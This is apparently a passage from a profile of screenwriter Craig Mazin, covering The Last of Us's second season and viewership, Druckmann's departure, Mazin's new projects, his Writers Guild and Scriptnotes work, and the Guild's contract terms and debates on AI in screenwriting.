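*Part II* begins a few years later, with Joel and Ellie living in a fortified town in Wyoming. Early in the game, a young woman named Abby beats Joel to death with a golf club in front of Ellie, who goes to Seattle for revenge. About halfway through, the player has to replay the same three days as Abby and learns that Joel killed her father, the Fireflies' doctor.

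Mazin kept Joel's murder early, in "Through the Valley", the second of the season's seven episodes. Many viewers knew from the game that it was coming, and he thought that making them wait would only torment them. But he and his co-writers revealed Abby's motive earlier than the game does. In the first episode she swears revenge for the massacre at the hospital, and in the second she tells Joel who her father was before she kills him. Because the writers had split the game across more than one season, they would otherwise have had to hide her motive for about two years. The change weakened a valuable effect of the game, in which players hate Abby before they understand her, because viewers who know her reasons from the start have less to reconsider later.

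The episode also adds a huge attack on the town by the infected, which is not in the game. Several reviewers compared it to the best battles in *Game of Thrones*. Simon Cardy of IGN thought the attack overshadowed more important moments.

The sixth episode, "The Price", changes the order of the game's scenes more than their content. *Part II* spreads its flashbacks of Joel and Ellie through the story and places the most important one in the final minutes. In that scene, set the night before Joel dies, Ellie tells him that she may never forgive him but would like to try. The series puts most of the flashbacks in this one episode, which Druckmann directed, and ends it with that conversation. Many critics considered it the high point of the season, though some said it reminded them how much they had missed the pair in the other episodes. Mazin will have to end the third season without the game's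 final scene or find a new use for it.

### The two seasons compared

| | Season one (2023) | Season two (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 9 | 7 |
| Premiere, first-night US viewers, HBO and streaming | 4.7m | 5.3m |
| Finale, first-night US viewers, HBO and streaming | 8.2m | 3.7m |
| Average US viewers on the HBO channel alone | 0.82m | 0.74m |
| Average per episode after later viewing | Almost 32m (US) | Almost 37m (worldwide) |
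| Positive reviews on Rotten Tomatoes | 96% of 488 | 92% of 272 |
| Metacritic score from 44 reviews | 84 | 81 |
| Emmy nominations | 24 | 16 |
| Emmy wins | 8 | 1 |

The first season's average of 32 million viewers covers only the United States, while the second season's 37 million is a worldwide figure, so the two don't show whether the audience grew. The first-night figures are easier to compare. The first season's audience grew by about three-quarters between its premiere and its finale, as people recommended it to one another. The second season opened higher and then lost viewers. Its finale aired on a holiday weekend, which probably exaggerates the fall, but the figures for the HBO channel alone had also slipped since the premiere.

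Critics liked both seasons of The Last of Us. Its Rotten Tomatoes score, which is the share of reviews that are positive, and its Metacritic score, which is an average of review scores, both fell only slightly from the first season to the second. Reviewers mainly complained about the pacing and a story that seemed unfinished.

Viewers who left ratings were much harsher. On Rotten Tomatoes, more than four-fifths of audience ratings were positive for the first season, but fewer than half were for the second. These ratings come from whoever chooses to leave one, and some people used them to attack the same-sex romance or the appearance of Bella Ramsey, who plays Ellie. Others objected to the writing. They missed Joel, found Ellie too childish for someone set on revenge, or disliked waiting two years after a cliffhanger.

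The first season won eight Emmys, all at the Creative Arts ceremony, which covers guest acting and most of the technical categories. Offerman and Storm Reid won for their guest roles. Mazin has not won an Emmy for *The Last of Us*.

He defended the second season mainly on the grounds of its structure. The writers had considered weaving Ellie's and Abby's stories together, but he wanted to preserve "the genetics of how this story functions." He admitted they were "breaking quite a few rules" of television and said this was the point, because the audience is denied both its heroes and its villains. He also said HBO's executives understood that it would be a different show each season.

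Mazin's defence is a reasonable answer to people who thought the story was incomplete, since the season covers only half of it. But viewers must wait for the next season to continue after the switch to Abby, while players can carry on the same evening. His defence also does little to answer those who had no objection to the structure but thought Ellie was badly written.

### Druckmann's departure

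HBO renewed the series for a third season in April 2025, a few days before the second began. Druckmann and Gross had joined Mazin in the writers' room for the third season that February, but both stepped away in July. Druckmann said he wanted to concentrate on Naughty Dog, where he was making a new game, *Intergalactic: The Heretic Prophet*. He left before the main work on the scripts began and hoped the season would be as faithful to the game as the first had been. Mazin became the sole showrunner.

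In September 2026 Druckmann distanced himself further from the series, telling the Washington Post that he "wasn't involved in shaping this season's creative direction" and that Naughty Dog had no creative role in it either, as reported in GamesRadar+'s *Neil Druckmann doubles down on distancing Naughty Dog*. He added that the studio was still the steward of *The Last of Us* and was working on a couple of other projects.

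Neither man has publicly described a quarrel, and the official explanation is believable because Druckmann had already struggled to do both jobs during the first season. But he did not have to speak for the whole company. He remains an executive producer, so viewers will not be able to tell from the credits alone how little he contributed to the new episodes. Mazin will get most of the praise or blame for them.

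Druckmann also said that the third season would wrap up the story. Bloys was slightly more cautious that month, saying he thought Mazin had "planned it as the final season" (Griffin, 2026, *The Last of Us future after season 3 addressed by HBO boss*). As late as July 2025, Mazin had not decided whether he would need a fourth. The new season follows Abby, played by Kaitlyn Dever, and gives Ellie a smaller part. Mazin has at least eight episodes to cover Abby's three days in Seattle and then everything that happens after she and Ellie meet.

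Filming began in British Columbia in March 2026. In September GamesRadar+ expected it to finish in November, but the schedule now runs to February 2027. HBO plans to release the season later that year.

### *The Sheep Detectives* and *Baldur's Gate*

Mazin's next film to reach cinemas, *The Sheep Detectives*, opened on May 8, 2026, but he had written it in 2016, three years before *Chernobyl* aired. It adapts Leonie Swann's novel *Three Bags Full*. A shepherd, played by Hugh Jackman, reads detective stories aloud to his flock every night. When somebody murders him, the sheep use what they have learned from the books to look for the killer. Kyle Balda, co-director of *Minions*, directed the film, and Ramsey voices one of the sheep. It is a family comedy, but Mazin wrote it when he was already trying to get away from the work that studios were offering him. The script was ten years old when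 the film opened, so it is poor evidence of what he wants to write now.

In February 2026 HBO announced that Mazin's next series would be based on *Baldur's Gate*, fantasy games set in the world of *Dungeons & Dragons*. HBO is making it with Hasbro, the toy company that owns *Dungeons & Dragons*. The Belgian studio Larian developed the most recent game, *Baldur's Gate 3* (2023). The series will continue that game's story instead of adapting it, according to Telepolis.pl's Polish report *HBO oficjalnie potwierdziło*.

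Every player of *The Last of Us* reaches the same ending, so Mazin could decide scene by scene what to keep. He cannot simply repeat that method with *Baldur's Gate 3*, where players decide who lives, who falls in love with whom and what becomes of the city. A sequel has to treat some of those outcomes as the ones that happened, which contradicts what many players remember doing. But Mazin will have no original scenes to match and no existing order to follow.

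Mazin would like to cast actors from Baldur's Gate 3 in his series, even if they have to play new characters, PlayGround.ru reported in *Шоураннер сериала по Baldur's Gate хочет вернуть актёров из Baldur's Gate 3*. In June 2026, the actor who plays Karlach, one of the player's companions, sounded hopeful, saying that the series would see the key cast "represented meaningfully" (Russell, 2026, *Baldur's Gate 3 Karlach actor teases more about whether the "key cast" will return*). That could mean anything from leading roles to brief appearances.

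## The Writers Guild, Scriptnotes and Mazin's views on AI

### Guild politics

Mazin was active in the Guild long before he became well known for his television work. Members of its West branch elected him to their board of directors in 2004, and he served until September 2006 without seeking another term. He also sat on the committee that negotiated with the studios in 2004. He and Ted Elliott, a fellow board member who co-wrote the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films, ran The Artful Writer, a website about the concerns of working screenwriters, for seven years until it closed in 2011.

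In July 2019, weeks after *Chernobyl* ended, Mazin ran for vice president of the Writers Guild of America West. The Guild was then fighting Hollywood's talent agencies over packaging fees, which studios pay an agency for supplying several of the people on a series. Writers thought the fees gave agents a reason to protect the studio's budget instead of their clients' pay, and that April the Guild had told members to fire agents who would not give up the fees. Mazin joined the slate of Phyllis Nagy, the screenwriter of *Carol*, who was challenging the Guild's president, David Goodman. They mainly called for the Guild to resume negotiating with the agencies. Mazin withdrew at the end of July, citing a family issue, and Goodman beat Nagy easily.

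### *Scriptnotes*

Mazin has probably reached more writers through *Scriptnotes*, the weekly podcast that he and John August started in 2011. August and Mazin's *Scriptnotes Podcast* lists 763 numbered episodes released by December 1, 2026. A typical episode has a main topic, such as road movies or meetings with executives, followed by listeners' questions and a recommendation from each host. Paying subscribers also get a bonus segment. In the Three Page Challenge, the hosts criticise the opening pages of a listener's script, and in How Would This Be a Movie? they work out how to adapt stories from the news. Guests in 2026 included Aaron Sorkin and Andrew Stanton, the director of *Finding Nemo*.

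August and Mazin (2026) reported in *Scriptnotes, Episode 718* that the show had passed 15 million downloads, 1.6 million of them in 2025. Each episode had 25,000 to 30,000 listeners, and about 4,500 people paid to subscribe. August recalled once comparing the show to Bon Jovi filling a stadium, which Mazin corrected to "a small arena." The hosts spend whatever the podcast earns, so it makes no profit.

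The *Scriptnotes* book, which condenses the podcast's advice, came out in late 2025. Mazin had speculated that it might be the only screenwriting manual by people who had done the job repeatedly for decades. A listener pointed out that Thomas Lennon and Robert Ben Garant had already written *Writing Movies for Fun and Profit*, and Mazin conceded the point at once.

### A lesson in detail

The hosts often teach by examining why something works. In *Scriptnotes, Episode 734* (2026), August and Mazin talk to Katie Dippold about *Widow's Bay*, her Apple TV series about the mayor of a New England island who wants to attract tourists, though the locals warn him, correctly, that the place is cursed. Dippold wrote the first version about 18 years earlier, and it helped get her a job on the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*. It was nearly all jokes, and she came to doubt that she would watch it herself,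 because she also wanted to be scared. She kept reworking it, and for years it was neither funny nor frightening.

Mazin picks out a moment from the second episode, when the mayor is alone in a haunted inn and opens a cabinet of board games. One is called Daddy's Home, and the daddy is clearly drunk and angry. Another box has a picture of a tooth and the word "teeth," and there is a card game called Run. Mazin says the details are so specific that he could smell the room. Dippold says she doesn't mind if viewers miss details like these. Because the show doesn't pause for a laugh, the games can be funny and still make the inn more sinister.

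Earlier in the same episode, August wonders who listens to the podcast, and Dippold imagines that everyone is aged 60 to 62. Mazin says 64 would have been bad and 62 is correct. He doesn't explain why, but 60 to 64 sounds like an age range on a real survey, while 60 to 62 is absurdly narrow. The example doesn't give listeners a rule, but it can teach them to check their own scripts for details that are merely plausible. The hosts only praise Dippold, a guest with a new series to promote, so the Three Page Challenge is a better place to hear their criticism.

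### The 2023 strike

The Guild renegotiates the MBA every few years with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services. In May 2023 the talks failed and the writers went on strike. Their demands included better pay for streaming hits, a minimum number of writers on each series and limits on AI. The two sides reached a tentative agreement after 146 days, and the Guild valued it at $233 million a year.

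August was on the negotiating committee and Mazin was not, so they had barely discussed the deal before they went through it point by point in *Scriptnotes, Episode 613* (August and Mazin, 2023). Mazin was thrilled with it and couldn't see why the studios had found any of it hard to agree to. He thought the most important gain was a new bonus for writers of streaming hits. A show qualifies if its viewing in the first 90 days is equivalent to at least 20% of the service's American subscribers. He expected the next fight to be over that threshold. The 2026 contract kept it at 20% but raises the bonus by half for projects released after January 1, 2027 (WGA, 2026).

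The Guild had asked for minimum weekly pay for writers who stay on a series during editing, partly on the grounds that editing is writing. Mazin said it isn't, at least as the contract defines writing, and warned that companies would offer to pay only for time spent on new pages. August replied that some of these writers were writing new scenes and dialogue for less than Guild minimums. The Guild did not win this demand in 2023.

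### The second step

Studios often guaranteed a screenwriter only one draft. They usually paid half the fee at the start and half when the writer handed in the script. The producer, who had one chance to impress the studio, could keep asking for changes before then. Mazin described producers "going crazy for seven months." The writer, afraid of losing the job, made the changes without extra pay and waited for the rest of the fee.

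A second step is a guaranteed, paid rewrite after the first draft. It gives the writer a polite way to refuse free work, because the changes can wait for the rewrite. It also helps the producer, who gets a second chance with the studio.

Mazin said he proposed guaranteeing writers a second step while he was on the negotiating committee in 2004. "It took 19 years," he told August. The 2023 contract gave that guarantee to writers earning up to twice the Guild minimum for a first draft, and the 2026 contract raised the limit to 225% of the minimum. Under the 2026 contract, the companies also agreed to tell producers that only the person named in the writer's contract can request rewrites or accept a draft.

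The 2023 contract also sped up payment for writers earning up to twice the minimum. They can now invoice for another quarter of the fee after nine weeks, even if they haven't delivered the script. Mazin liked this partly because the invoice would alert the studio that a draft was late.

He doubted that the second step would earn writers much more money at first. He valued it because new screenwriters could learn the job without feeling "always one draft away from being fired." With his record of hits, he was presumably too well paid to benefit from it himself.

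### Minimum staffing

The staffing rule affected Mazin more directly. The 2023 contract requires most series to employ at least three writer-producers (more senior writers), with additional staff for longer seasons. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that the rule does not apply if one writer or writing team writes every episode. Mazin wrote every episode of *Chernobyl* but had co-writers on *The Last of Us*.

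Mazin welcomed the exception but wished the Guild had included it from the start, which would have spared members a quarrel about writers such as Mike White, who wrote *The White Lotus* alone. If 99% of shows already used a group of writers, as the argument went, he saw little reason to "obsess" over the rest. Still, he called himself "one member of a union with over 10,000 members" and said he was glad it had won what most of them wanted.

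Jason Blum, a producer who runs the horror company Blumhouse, objected to the demand during the strike. He said that making companies hire people they weren't going to use helped nobody, least of all the people hired. August answered that unions routinely set staffing levels, and that a production can't choose to do without assistant directors either. But the exception doesn't fully address Blum's objection, because a showrunner who wants to write nine out of ten episodes alone still has to hire the other writers.

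### AI during the strike

In June 2023, August and Mazin discussed AI with Christopher McQuarrie, writer and director of several *Mission: Impossible* films, in *Scriptnotes, Episode 600* (August and Mazin, 2023). August read an argument by the journalist Alissa Wilkinson that AI would never write anything as good as *Succession*, but that the entertainment industry runs on cheap imitations of good things. Mazin agreed, and admitted that he had probably written things AI could do decently. He still wanted studios to choose a mediocre human over a mediocre machine, because people have to be mediocre before they can be great. He thought Hollywood's unions should insist on one simple term, "only humans write stuff."

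McQuarrie played devil's advocate and said he would hire the machine because it was faster, and studios often need a script quickly to budget the film. He himself thought AI could imitate empathy and taste but not supply them. He thought the future belonged to writers who also produce, who can stay to fix the script and get the film made. He predicted that studios would get around a humans-only rule by paying writers to put their names on AI scripts.

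That August, Mazin and Blum appeared together on Deadline's podcast *Strike Talk*. Blum called the fear of AI "super overblown" and said people were frantic about something they didn't really understand. We Got This Covered's *Is the threat of AI real or overblown?* (2023) quotes Mazin's advice to the studios to shut up and give the writers what they wanted. He said that if a "Craig bot" could do his job in five years, the Guild and the studio executives would be gone, and if it couldn't, everybody would be laughing about it.

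By this reasoning, the studios had nothing to lose by giving in. But Mazin left out a more likely outcome, in which AI does part of a writer's job and the studio pays the writer less for the rest. In that case, rules on AI would cost the studios money, which gave them a reason to resist.

### What the 2023 contract says about AI

The Guild won rules that mainly protect writers from that kind of pay cut. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members updated in November 2026, gives these terms:

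- AI is not a writer, so nothing it writes counts as literary material. This covers both generative AI and the older kinds used in visual effects.
- If a company gives a writer unpublished material that generative AI produced, it can't treat that material as an earlier draft and pay only a rewrite fee. The material also doesn't count as source material for credits, and can't cost the writer separated rights, which cover uses such as remakes.
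- A writer may use AI if the company consents and the writer follows its policies, but the company can't require it.
- The company must tell the writer if AI generated any of the material it hands over.
- The Guild reserves the right to argue that the MBA or other law forbids using writers' material to train AI.
- The companies agreed to meet the Guild to discuss how they use AI and how they intend to use it.

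In episode 613, Mazin said the contract had dealt with AI exactly as it should have, as far as anyone could, but added that "the nightmare is still emerging." He doubted that writers could stop studios from training AI on the scripts they own, because the Guild would have to persuade a court that a company can't use its own copyrighted material. August thought separated rights might give writers some control, and Mazin agreed that writers would do better with that approach than in court. August pointed out that Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI had not signed the MBA, so it did not bind them.

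### Resignation and the case for fighting

In November 2024, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Apple, Anthropic, Meta and other companies had trained AI on dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. The dialogue came from a website that collects subtitles. Mazin and August discussed the report in episode 669 of *Scriptnotes*, which they recorded the day after Thanksgiving.

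Mazin said he felt "a sense of general resignation" about AI and that "the WGA isn't Batman." Studios own the scripts, so only they could sue, and he suspected that Apple and Amazon would be happy to replace writers. He thought lawsuits would take too long, although European regulators might make a difference. Even if a court banned training on scripts, companies could train a new model on the output of an old one that had already used them. He also thought the public would have the final say, and that writers would lose if people were happy with an AI version of *Friends*. In his view, writers could control only whether to sell the copyright in their original work.

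Mazin thought letting a machine read everything was no worse than reading a book, but he considered it plagiarism to pass off the machine's imitations as original. His co-host August worried about competing with an imitation of himself that could work day and night. But August called the fight over training data "a dumb hill to die on", because removing every Guild member's work from the data would make the models only slightly worse, and they could still take writers' jobs. He wanted writers to defend the protections they had and decide for themselves which tools to use.

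On December 11, 2024, less than two weeks after the recording, the Guild wrote to the heads of seven studios urging them to stop AI companies from stealing writers' work. It agreed with Mazin that the studios held the copyright, but saw this as a reason to press them to act. In Written By, the Guild's magazine, John Rogers, co-chair of its AI committee, warned that studios would take advantage if the Guild became less vigilant. By then the Guild had met with every major studio and found no evidence that any was using AI to write scripts. That is encouraging, though a studio breaking the rules would have little reason to admit it.

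The Guild has also supported copyright owners in court. In November 2025 it joined a brief against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. An appeals court ruled against Ross in September 2026 but distinguished the search tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The Guild joined two more briefs in October 2026, supporting *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI.

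Jack Thorne, the British screenwriter who co-created *Adolescence*, has made a more emotional case for resisting AI. In a September 2026 speech, published in *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure* (Woodley, 2026), he compared AI to the enclosure of common land and said writers "must fight the destruction of our profession."

Mazin is right that screenwriters who have sold their copyright are in a weak legal position. But he was too quick to dismiss a fight because it couldn't stop AI. Writers could still win payment, or at least the right to know how companies use their work. Mazin had waited 19 years for the second step, so he knew the Guild could win things that had once seemed out of reach.

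### Mazin's views in 2026

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license its characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company. When August said he disliked entertainment companies making deals to train AI on writers' work, Mazin replied, "I really don't like that." He compared Disney to the music companies that had let Spotify have their songs for a few cents a track. He also expected users to get around any limits on how they could use the characters.

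The Guild gained a limited safeguard against such licences in its next contract. August (2026), co-chair of the negotiating committee, introduced the deal in *Sidecast*, an offshoot of the podcast. The two sides reached it in less than a month, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026), and the Guild's priority was its health fund. The contract keeps all the 2023 AI protections. A company must now also give the Guild written notice if it licenses writers' scripts, or the films and series made from them, to train a commercial generative AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment for writers.

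This right to be told gives the Guild no veto and guarantees writers no money. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) described the change as making such licences "slightly more onerous." The contract runs until May 1, 2030.

By May 2026 Mazin sounded more hopeful. When August asked in episode 734 whether films and television would still exist in five or ten years, Mazin said he was optimistic because people are "obsessed with authenticity." He said they will pay more for a natural diamond even though they can't tell it from an artificial one without an instrument. August brought up the board games in *Widow's Bay* and said somebody still had to decide what was in the cupboard. Mazin said he would dismiss the games as a hallucination if AI had invented them, but "if a human does it, it's a choice." He also argued that studios had a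 reason to keep human writers, because nobody would need a studio if anyone could generate a film by pressing a button. He thought the film academy's new rule that only human-written screenplays could compete for Oscars was reasonable.

As in 2024, Mazin believed that audiences would decide, but he was now more confident that they would choose human work. He didn't have much evidence, but mentioned his younger daughter's love of old sitcoms and the strong opening of *The Devil Wears Prada 2*. August was optimistic too, but thought daytime soap operas were very vulnerable to AI.

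The diamond comparison also has the problem that viewers who can't tell human writing from AI writing can favour human writing only if somebody tells them which is which. Mazin had said in episode 669 that the law would have to make AI identify its own work. In April 2026 the Guild endorsed a bill in Congress to develop standards for labelling AI-generated content.
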